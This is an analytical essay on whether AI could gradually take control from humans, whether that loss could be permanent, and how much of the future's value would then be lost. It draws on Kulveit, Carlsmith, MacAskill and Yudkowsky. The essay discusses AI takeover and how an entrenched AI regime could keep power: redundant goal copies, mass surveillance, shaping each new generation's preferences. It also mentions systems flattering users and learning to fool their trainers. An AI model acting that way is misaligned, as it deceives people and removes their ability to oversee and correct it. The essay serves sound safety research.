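People would still have their votes, which might be enough to preserve their political influence. Pensioners in many countries pay less tax than workers and cannot strike, yet politicians try hard to please them. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence as soon as they lost their economic value. However, a government that cancelled the next election today would face opposition from the pensioners' children, and from the nurses, soldiers and judges whose work it needs. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues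 describe, the government would no longer need any of these people's work.

### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, it would only move the economic problem. People who had lost their wages would then depend on the state for their income, just when the state needed them less than ever. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI media would gain more control over what they read. AI companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the resulting weaker rules would make them richer still.

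Control could pass to machines without a plot to seize it. 80,000 Hours describes how this might look to the people involved. A financial firm lets an AI system trade on its behalf and makes more money than its rivals, so the rivals do the same. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI system, and the share price collapses because the system had a much better strategy. Each decision to rely on AI is sensible for whoever makes it, and after a while nobody can compete without it.

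*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose their power. The advanced chips that AI needs come from a few very complicated factories that depend on peaceful trade, and a society that was falling apart might be unable to keep making them. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario of riots and war than for that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy can keep growing throughout.

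### Would the owners still be in charge?

Another objection is that people would own the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that human wages will disappear but points out that the income would go to the owners of capital. If AI systems earned wages, competition among huge numbers of copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would still have most of the money, so companies would have to make what people wanted to buy. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter noted that shareholders already know very little about what their companies are doing, but still expected the owners of AI-run companies to receive most of the surplus.

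But owners can lose power without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most of the landowners kept their land, but land came to matter less. Shareholders today also don't need to understand a company themselves, because auditors, regulators and journalists do. If no human understood what a company was doing, its owners would be like the official with 400 files a day. They could dismiss the AI system that ran it, but they wouldn't know whether they should.

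Even if the objection works, it applies only to people who own a lot. In the same notes, the author accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated, and describes a world in which a few owners and officials control AI while everyone else loses influence. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in that world by Bales's definition, even though almost no one would have a say. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as a world in which aligned AI leaves everybody powerless.

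### Would anyone act on a warning?

It is harder to see how the most powerful people could lose control if their AI systems were aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies, each with a superintelligent adviser that truthfully explained where things were heading. Only a few dozen people would have to reach an agreement, and they would have a reason to keep their promises because they would deal with each other repeatedly. They would also have time, since the process is supposed to be gradual.

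Good advice doesn't always lead to agreement, though. Since 1990, governments have received regular scientific reports on climate change, yet global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half. The comparison may be too gloomy, because far fewer countries would have to cooperate on AI than on emissions. But a leader who believes a rival is about to get ahead may ignore a warning she knows to be true.

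The notes then make the strongest case they can for the other side, which the author found more convincing than expected. This scenario has about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Many customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down bad news, so companies sell more of them. Truthful systems are still available, but most people treat their warnings as an attack. The few who listen tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Alignment would then fail because too few customers wanted it, even if engineers knew how to achieve it.

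The notes also question whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be a loss of control at all. People are often selfish and badly informed, and an AI system that shared their aims might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. This seems right as long as people could take the decisions back. If they couldn't, they would be relying on the system's aims and their own never changing.

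### Will it happen slowly enough to manage?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to be important in the way electricity was, and to spread about as gradually. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but hospitals, banks and courts take a long time to reorganise around it, and they have to comply with safety rules and avoid lawsuits. People would have time to adapt, and a growing share of their work would be directing and checking AI systems.

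Slow change wouldn't by itself rule out the route Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could take decades. The main disagreement is over what competition rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will usually reward human control, because a business can't rely on a system that nobody keeps in check. Kulveit and colleagues think firms with strict human oversight will be too slow to survive.

Keeping a person in the process could improve decisions at first and later stop helping. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. For some years afterward, strong players working with computers could still beat computers playing alone. Today the human partner mostly hinders the computer. If the same thing happens in lending or medicine, the case for keeping a person in the process will weaken each year.

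Unlike a chess game, a national budget or a divorce law has no rules that settle what counts as success. Someone who overrules an AI system on such a matter because she wants something different isn't making a mistake, as she would be if she overruled it about a chess move. Humans may therefore always have a reason to make these choices themselves, although competition between countries could put those that choose anything but growth and military strength at a disadvantage.

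### What researchers have measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers could track measures such as labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. They also suggest measuring how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. They looked for cases in which the chatbot might leave users with false beliefs, make value judgements on their behalf, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, but so many people use chatbots that even a rare problem can affect many of them.

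The study is about individuals, so it provides little evidence about the course of civilisation. A million people could take bad advice about their marriages and suffer for it without any change in who governs. A slight push in the same direction across many conversations could change an election, yet be almost invisible in any one of them. A search for harmful conversations would also miss a minister who repeatedly asked a chatbot to draft laws and received sensible ones.

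## Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence they describe "effectively irreversible", but they write far more about how people would lose influence than about why they could never regain it. A temporary loss would be very different. Estonia lost its independence in 1940 and regained it in 1991. That was too late for the many Estonians who had died in Soviet labour camps, but the country could decide its own future again. A century under AI rule might likewise be one of the worst in human history and still take up only a ten-millionth of the billion years for which the Earth should remain habitable. Anyone who calls the loss of control an existential catastrophe has to show that it would probably be permanent, or last so long that little of value remained to recover.

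### Who could undo it

Whether people could reverse the change depends on who would be able to do it, what they would have to give up, and whether they would need the new rulers' consent.

Political unions differ in whether a member can leave freely. A country can leave the European Union by giving two years' notice, even if the other members never agree terms with it. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1869 that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states. Eleven states had recently tried to leave without consent and lost a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

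Suppose AI systems run a country's farms, hospitals and power stations. If any elected government could replace them within a year, even at the risk of certain recession, people are still in charge. If replacing them would stop food deliveries for months, a government would hardly dare to try. Replacing them could also become harder without anyone intending it, since after two generations there might be nobody left who could run the grid by hand.

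Whether the loss would be permanent depends most on whether people would need the rulers' consent to recover control. If they would, their courage and ingenuity would make little difference, and the outcome would depend on what the rulers wanted.

### Goals that never change

Ord uses "lock-in" for the point at which key features of a civilisation become almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), instead defines it by probability. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if there was real uncertainty about it beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This definition covers a dictator who could restore elections tomorrow but never will. It isn't clear that Ord's does, since the dictator could easily make the change.

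"AGI and Lock-In" defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. No human regime has lasted nearly that long. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the paper cites, thinks the deaths of leaders did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China.

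An AI ruler need not die, though that alone might not prolong its rule much. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. But an institution could also copy an AI system's goals exactly and use the copies to correct errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of picking up an error in a given year, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and each year restores any copy that disagrees with the other two, an error can persist only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability falls to about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents would also protect the goals from an earthquake or a fire.

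A system that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals, even if the original goals are stored exactly. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a world government might guard against this. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store the original AGI, and periodically reload it to check that the working versions still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. A government that was still worried about drift could forbid research in philosophy, or halt progress altogether.

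The last threat is other people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume the institution already dominates the world and has no foreign enemies. They ask whether it could prevent rebellion by having an AI system watch every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world output. The plan therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper, which they expect. They also think the institution could manage with far less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building terrible weapons, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

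MacAskill adds that rulers would not need surveillance if they could choose the preferences of each new generation. Citizens would then support the regime sincerely and have no wish to undo the change.

These claims are about what is feasible, not whether anyone would do it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his earlier discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but only for an institution that people deliberately build from AI systems that do what their makers intended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expressly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned systems had taken over. Such systems would exist because their makers had failed to control their goals, and the systems might be no better at controlling the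 goals of any successors they built.

That gap is less serious than it looks, because humans could remain powerless for ever while the rulers' goals kept changing.

### Russell's gorillas

Gorillas already live under the power of a more intelligent species. Stuart Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His 2019 book *Human Compatible* calls the danger of making something more intelligent than ourselves "the gorilla problem". *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) describes the human version as the problem of "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves".

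Nobody set out to make gorillas' lack of power permanent. Over the past few centuries, kingdoms and colonial empires have come and gone in the parts of Africa where they live, and human values have changed enormously, including attitudes to gorillas. A hundred years ago, hunters shot them as trophies. Now rangers protect them, and the number of mountain gorillas has risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand. Yet gorillas have no more say over what happens to them than they had before. They couldn't take back their forests however hard they tried, and their protection depends on humans continuing to care about them.

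The comparison has limits. Unlike gorillas, humans under AI rule could plan a revolt, make a promise or write down what they had lost. They would also have designed the first of their rulers. According to Fortson, Russell himself doesn't accept that machines would treat people as people have treated other species. He hopes to avoid the problem by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore keep deferring to them.

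### What excluded people had to bargain with

A closer comparison is with people who gained power after other people had shut them out of it. In the 1930s fewer than 200,000 British people lived in India, among about 350 million Indians, and they relied on Indian soldiers, policemen, clerks and taxpayers to run the country. Mohandas Gandhi had seen this weakness by 1909, when he wrote, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." His later campaigns tried to take India back by withdrawing this help. Indians resigned from government posts, boycotted British cloth and made their own salt in defiance of the salt tax.

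Britain's enemies also helped. In March 1942, with Japanese troops advancing through Burma, the British government sent Stafford Cripps to offer India self-government after the war in return for its support. The Indian National Congress rejected the offer, but Britain would probably not have made it if it hadn't needed Indian help against Japan. In 1946 thousands of Indian sailors mutinied. By then Britain was deep in debt and could no longer rely on the forces that held India for it, and it left in August 1947. Historians disagree about how much each of these factors mattered, but most of the factors gave Indians leverage because Britain needed their help.

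Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 through persuasion and a quarrel among the rulers, though they had much less power to threaten anyone. About 32,000 of them signed petitions, and some men in parliament supported them. The bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18 because two members who opposed women's suffrage voted for it to embarrass the premier, Richard Seddon.

Humans under AI rule would have lost most of the leverage the Indians used, because a strike or a mutiny achieves little against rulers who don't depend on human workers or soldiers. Humans might still be able to argue and petition, as the women of New Zealand did, and AI systems trained on human writing might be open to persuasion. But the men who voted in 1893 had mothers, wives and daughters, and they gave up fairly little by sharing the vote. AI rulers might have to give up nearly everything they were working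 for if they returned civilisation to human control.

Both cases are also successes, but many other excluded peoples never regained control. British rulers in India wanted taxes, soldiers and trade, all of which required Indians. Settlers in North America mostly wanted land, which they could farm without the people who already lived there, so those people had much less to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more expressive than ever, with new tools for making art and wider audiences for it, but remain marginal within the states around them. AI systems that needed land and energy but no human labour would be more like the settlers than like the British in India.

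### Drift, rivalry and generosity

Few of the ways in which an AI ruler's goals could change would lead it to put humans back in charge. This weakens the usual argument against permanence, which is that no ruler's goals stay fixed for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift, and over a million years even a rare one would matter. But drift would help people only if it made the rulers want to return power to humans or become careless about keeping it. An AI ruler might instead come to care about different kinds of mathematics, or about AI systems in another part of the galaxy.

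Rivalry between AI systems looks more promising, since one side might want human allies, as Britain did in 1942. But humans would need something to offer, and whatever they were promised in return might be withdrawn once the war was over. Rivalry could also end in a stalemate. MacAskill points out that if advanced technology makes territory much easier to defend than to attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely, without any of them ruling the rest. Humans could probably keep any territory they held when this began, but if they had none they would never gain any by force, which is a reason to care how much they hold at the start.

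Rulers might also give power back. MacAskill allows that even a world dictator might do this, or might reflect and develop better values, but he thinks such reflection would be less likely in someone who never had to listen to an opponent. The technology that could preserve a refusal to share power could also preserve a promise to return it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few it endorsed, such as democratic voting. People could therefore try to lock in their right to take decisions back, but only while they still had control.

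### How fast the chance of recovery would have to shrink

Even if humans had only a small chance of regaining control each year, they would almost certainly do so eventually, provided that chance never fell. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the probability that they still hadn't regained control after $n$ years would be $0.999^n$, or about 0.005% after 10,000 years.

Now suppose that the yearly chance of humans regaining control starts at 0.1% but halves each century, as the rulers learn from their mistakes and people forget how to do without them. The yearly chances add up to 10 percentage points over the first century, 5 over the second and 2.5 over the third, so the total approaches 20 but never reaches it. The chance that humans never regain control is then about $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%.

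| Years since the loss | Still no recovery, constant chance | Still no recovery, halving chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 82% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 82% |

A permanent loss therefore requires people's prospects to shrink over time. The two columns are the same for the first century, so the generations with the most reason to act would find it very hard to tell which future they were in. Someone who thought the two patterns equally likely should put the chance of no recovery within 10,000 years at about 41%.

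MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" gives a reason to expect a government's chance of losing power to shrink over time. A government that can hold power for ten years may use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. Ten such terms would last just over 10,000 years. But for the government to last forever, its chance of losing power has to shrink fast enough. If that chance were 10% in every term, however long the term was, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and about a 6% chance of lasting beyond a billion years. If the chance began at 10% and halved with each term, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Even if such a government fell, another set of AI systems might replace it.

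The hopeful column in the table also assumes that people survive long enough to benefit. If each year under AI rule carried a 0.1% risk of extinction, as in an earlier example, and a 0.1% chance of regaining control, people would be as likely to die out first as to recover.

Recovery might also come too late to change much. With a constant 0.1% chance each year, people would wait 1,000 years on average. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. If settled systems are easy to defend, whoever sends the first craft may keep what they reach. Humans could then regain the Earth and find that AI systems had already claimed the nearby stars. That might be close to a full recovery for someone who cares mainly about human self-government, but most of the loss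 would remain for someone who hopes for Bostrom's 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life across the universe.

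## The argument that most of the future's value would be lost

A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe only if AI systems created far less value in the future than people would have. Carlsmith's last premise is that it would be one, and he gave this a credence of 95%, the highest of his six premises. He also said that he hadn't thought about it very much, and he defended it in about two pages.

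Other writers, before and since, have supplied much of what he left out. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Whoever steers civilisation largely determines how much value it contains.
2. AI systems that gain control without anyone intending it would have aims that differ from what is good.
3. Even modest differences in aims can forfeit most of the value.
4. Humans would have done much better if they had stayed in control.

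Most of the writing is about the AI systems, but the size of the loss depends just as much on the people they would replace.

### Does it matter who steers?

Carlsmith mentions Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast copper pit in Utah, to show how far an intelligent species can reshape its surroundings. Such a species also determines how other animals live. People keep more than 20 billion chickens at any one time, and how well those chickens live depends almost entirely on what people want from them and will pay for. Better technology would extend this control, so the aims of whoever was in control would matter even more.

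Competition could weaken this step. If rival powers had to put everything they had into growth and weapons, their aims would have little effect on what they did, and a human-run civilisation might end up much like one run by AI systems. In that case, losing control would do little to reduce the future's value. The step is most plausible when whoever is in charge has resources to spare.

### Would intelligent systems discover what is good?

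People who chose to share power with AI systems could study the systems' aims beforehand, but nobody would have that chance if the systems got out of control. The systems' aims would be whatever training happened to produce, and training can go wrong, as it did when a simple system learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened.

One objection is that a system that understood the world far better than people do might notice such mistakes in itself, work out what is really good, and act on it. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing. It doesn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty,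 even after it has learned what people mean by "good" and "right".

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in the sense of skill at finding means to an end. But they think a system could threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its own goals, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their own goals in this way. Stalin's wide reading and skill at outmanoeuvring nearly everyone around him did not make him kind.

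Reflection might not lead to good aims anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that reality "hits back" against a false belief, because predictions based on it fail. Nothing similar happens to an agent with a bad goal. A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, could say that an intelligent system would discover those truths. But the system would also have to care about them, and the chess program might carry on losing even after learning that losing at chess is pointless.

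A more practical reason to expect decent behaviour is that agents often do better when they cooperate and treat others well. Carlsmith finds this argument harder to assess, but he wouldn't rely on it. How much an agent gains by being nice depends on how much power the others have, and systems far more powerful than people would gain little from people's goodwill.

These replies show only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, not that actual systems would have bad ones. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain the goals that real systems develop. Carlsmith accepts in a note that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with intelligent systems strongly tending to have certain goals in practice. Whether the second step is true therefore depends mostly on how people train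 AI systems.

### Values learned from human writing

Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then reward them for being helpful and kind. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) thinks this will largely succeed in giving them aims that people would recognise as good. He points out that evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch a system constantly during training. He also expects AI systems to divide the world into similar concepts to people, which would make truly alien goals unlikely. He considers the models of early 2025 already nicer, more patient and more honest than most humans.

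Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls his note rough and gives reasons to doubt its optimism. Developers can reward a system only for appearing nice, and a system more capable than they are might learn to fool them. A growing part of training takes place in automated environments, where a computer checks whether the system has finished a task. This could produce drives such as making progress minute by minute, or never doing anything the task doesn't require. A civilisation organised around such drives might have little room for music or friendship. Davidson thinks these systems would still care somewhat about being helpful and honest, so they might create a great deal of value even if they wasted large parts of the future.

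How reassuring a kind chatbot should be also depends on how AI gains control. Carlsmith's 95% estimate assumes his earlier premises, under which AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage and disempowered nearly everyone. That would be good reason to think training had failed badly, even if the systems had once been polite.

If people handed over their jobs and decisions gradually, no AI system would have seized power, so the handover would not be evidence that the systems in charge had bad values. They might be as well-meaning as their makers had hoped. Carlsmith's figure was not meant to cover this case, and the argument would need another reason to expect bad results, such as competition that put well-meaning systems at a disadvantage.

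### One missing value

Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that if AI systems inherited most human values but not all of them, the result could be almost as bad as if they inherited none. He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth.

He gave three examples of minds that lack a single human value:

- A mind that never gets bored finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
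- A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, goes around feeling that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.
- A mind that wants everything people want except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this one is possible.)

Yudkowsky expected readers to call this narrow-minded. He replied that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he could never understand. But he thought such a galaxy would come about only if whoever was in charge wanted it, and a system whose goal was to make paperclips would make only paperclips. The wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which only some humans hold.

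Yudkowsky thought that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored, even though boredom is useful. Trying new things helps an agent find out what works, as when a newcomer to a town tries several restaurants. But an agent that only wanted the best dinner would stop looking once further searching was no longer worthwhile, and would then eat the same meal every night. He thought humans value novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved.

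His examples leave out a whole value, which is a large change. The AI researcher Katja Grace points out that these examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different from humans. A mind that got bored half as easily as people would presumably still seek some variety.

But there is a more general argument, which researchers call "extremal Goodhart" after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Up to a point, heavier babies are usually healthier, so a nurse who helps babies gain weight does them good, but a machine that made babies as heavy as possible would kill them. Similarly, slightly wrong aims might give good results within the range of things people can do today and terrible results when a superintelligence pursues them across a galaxy.

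In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith calls this the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. He adds that it isn't airtight, because its defenders would have to explain when and why pursuing the slightly wrong aim stops advancing the right one. The argument also assumes that the system pursues its aim to an extreme, since a machine that aimed only for a baby of healthy weight would do no harm.

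### Why good futures may be rare

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill support the third step, though they say little about AI takeover. They ask how easily a civilisation could reach a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. They count a future as worth less than half of the best one if a 50–50 gamble between the best one and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

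Many people would refuse that gamble if they could have what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth and beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such a future wouldn't obviously fall far short, but they conclude that it probably would.

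Proponents of this argument point to mistakes that even a happy society could make. It might stay in one solar system when it could have filled many. It might treat vast numbers of digital beings as software it owns, or give them all the vote and so lose whatever is distinctive about human values. It might fill the galaxy with blissful minds that have no friends or projects, which would waste nearly everything if friends and projects are what matter. Choosing friends and projects over bliss might be a similar waste if only bliss matters.

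Their simplest model treats the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each scoring between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five factors, including happiness, freedom and variety. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the value falls to about 0.07. When all five scores are random, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future better than 999 out of 1,000 others is worth about 0.48.

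The argument depends on multiplying the five scores. If the future's value were their average instead, the future with a single score of 0.1 would still be worth 0.74. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone who has everything. The comparison makes it plausible that one flaw can do disproportionate damage, but it doesn't show that one flaw can remove nine-tenths of the value. Few people would say that depression had removed that much of the value of a friend's life.

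They also have a more systematic argument, which begins with moral views on which value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these "linear" views a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The resources would also have to go to very particular uses, because the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. (Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would actually have done it.)

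Linear views have the strange consequence that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. This is a good reason to think that value has an upper limit, but many views with a limit are demanding too. If a view counts good and bad separately, with a limit on the value of each, a single solar system of misery could cancel half the value of a universe otherwise full of good lives.

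Only a narrow group of views avoids this. They add up the good and bad things first, then apply the limit to the total. On those views, if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn the whole from worthless to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe.

So every option leads to at least one conclusion that most people would reject. Someone who refuses the gamble and keeps common-sense utopia is not clearly making a mistake.

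### Small shares and happy accidents

People who would keep common-sense utopia can also object to the third step, because a hundred billion people could live superbly on a tiny share of the available resources. If AI systems took over the galaxy and left humans one star in a million, humans would still have at least 100,000 stars.

*On the fragility of values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent could make a good world even if human values were only part of what it wanted. A system that mostly wanted paperclips but also wanted people to flourish would probably give people one solar system, because this would help them enormously and barely reduce the number of paperclips it could make. Human values would then be fragile only in the sense that leaving them out altogether would be disastrous.

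How much value this saves depends on the same moral dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal weight to three views. Common-sense utopia has 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future on two of them, and 0.0001 on the third, which is linear. The average is about 0.53, so for this person a small share of the universe would preserve about half the value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a simple average is the right method, because it treats all three views as if they had the same amount at stake. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under simple averaging, this discovery would have cut the linear view's weight in any decision about a fixed number of lives to less than a billionth of what it had been. That seems absurd, since learning that the universe is bigger is no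 reason to care less about size. The methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the linear view more weight, so a small share would preserve less of the future's value.

AI systems might also have good lives themselves, whatever they were trying to achieve. Yudkowsky answers that valuable things exist because someone who values them works to create them. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* replies that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide even though nobody is trying to produce as much of it as possible.

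Evolution had no goal, but it produced joy, love and curiosity because creatures that had them left more descendants. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous". Something similar might happen among competing AI systems, if machines can have good lives at all. But evolution also produced parasites and chronic pain, so the good lives it led to may not outweigh the bad ones.

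### How well would people do?

Many catastrophes have happened under human control. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments. Often it wasn't obvious even to the victims that these practices were wrong. Today tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. An AI-run civilisation with no interest in meat would avoid this cruelty even if it were no kinder than humans.

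People disagree about what the present catastrophe is. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases, opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists point to extreme inequality. At most a few of these groups can be right about what is worst in the world, but if any of them is right, humans have gone badly wrong while in charge.

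The main point in people's favor is that some of them are trying to do better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the essay that follows *No Easy Eutopia*, compares this to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. A good future could likewise be a narrow target that people hit by aiming at it. Carlsmith wants humans to stay in control until they are mature enough to understand what is at stake in the paths open to them, though he doesn't claim that they have a deep right to power over AI systems.

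People might aim at different things, though, and the fragility of value makes this a serious problem. Carlsmith notes that several of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences of things that aren't real, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If these friends still wanted such futures after careful reflection, they would threaten the future Yudkowsky hopes for almost as much as a machine that made paperclips.

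Carlsmith borrows an analogy from Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines follow the same route through West Oakland, then split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. With unlimited power, however, a strict utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged, contented rats, and a strict believer might fill it with people singing hymns.

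Taken far enough, the argument implies that no one can trust anyone else with the future, or even their own future self if a book changes their mind. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks very many people would do far better with the future than an AI that fills it with paperclips. But if the future can still be valuable despite the differences between people, it might also be valuable despite some of the differences between people and AI systems.

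The four-step argument therefore works only if value is fragile enough that AI systems would lose most of it, but not so fragile that humans would too. Its defenders can reply that AI systems would probably differ from any human more than humans differ from one another, and that power among humans is usually spread across many groups, so whoever has the best values would probably have some of it. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that humans would preserve much more value than AI systems would.

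### The loss as a difference between two expectations

The loss is the expected value of the future under human control minus its expected value under AI control. The table uses illustrative numbers on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0.

| Case | Human control | AI control | Share of expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do badly | 20 | 5 | 75% |
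| AI systems do nearly as well as people | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| People do badly too | 6 | 5 | 17% |

AI control is worth 5 in both the first and last cases, but it is a disaster only in the first. By Greaves's test, AI control in the first case would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half the expected value, but not if the threshold is 90%.

The human number should be higher if people are likely to keep making moral progress and to pursue what is good once they are rich, and lower if they are likely to destroy themselves, live under permanent tyranny, or treat digital beings as they now treat chickens. MacAskill expects humanity, if it survives, to achieve less than a tenth of what it could, so he would start well below 20.

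The value assigned to an AI-run future rises if training on human writing produces humane systems, if those systems would leave people a generous share, or if their own lives would be good. It falls if a takeover would show that training had failed, or if competition would force the systems to pursue only growth. Suppose an AI-run future would be worth 20 if the systems had inherited human values and 1 if they hadn't. An expected value of 5 then requires about a 21% chance that they had. An expected value of 18, a loss of only a tenth, requires about an 89% chance, so someone who expects so small a loss has to be very confident that training will succeed.

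Some beliefs change both numbers. If all intelligent minds tended to discover what is good and act on it, people and AI systems would both do well, and it would matter much less who was in charge. Demanding moral views tend to lower both numbers, but they can still leave a large proportional gap. In the model with five factors, systems that scored 20% lower than people on every factor would achieve 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about a third, of what people would have achieved, whether human control was worth 20 or 2.

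In the second case, the absolute loss would be a little over 1 point instead of 13. If human control is worth only 2 points, efforts to make a human-run future better could be worth more than efforts to prevent an AI takeover.

### Takeover by a few people

Davidson compares an AI takeover with a takeover by one person or a small group using AI, and leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad. He is comparing the AI systems and people that would seize the world, rather than typical ones, because a typical person wouldn't do it.

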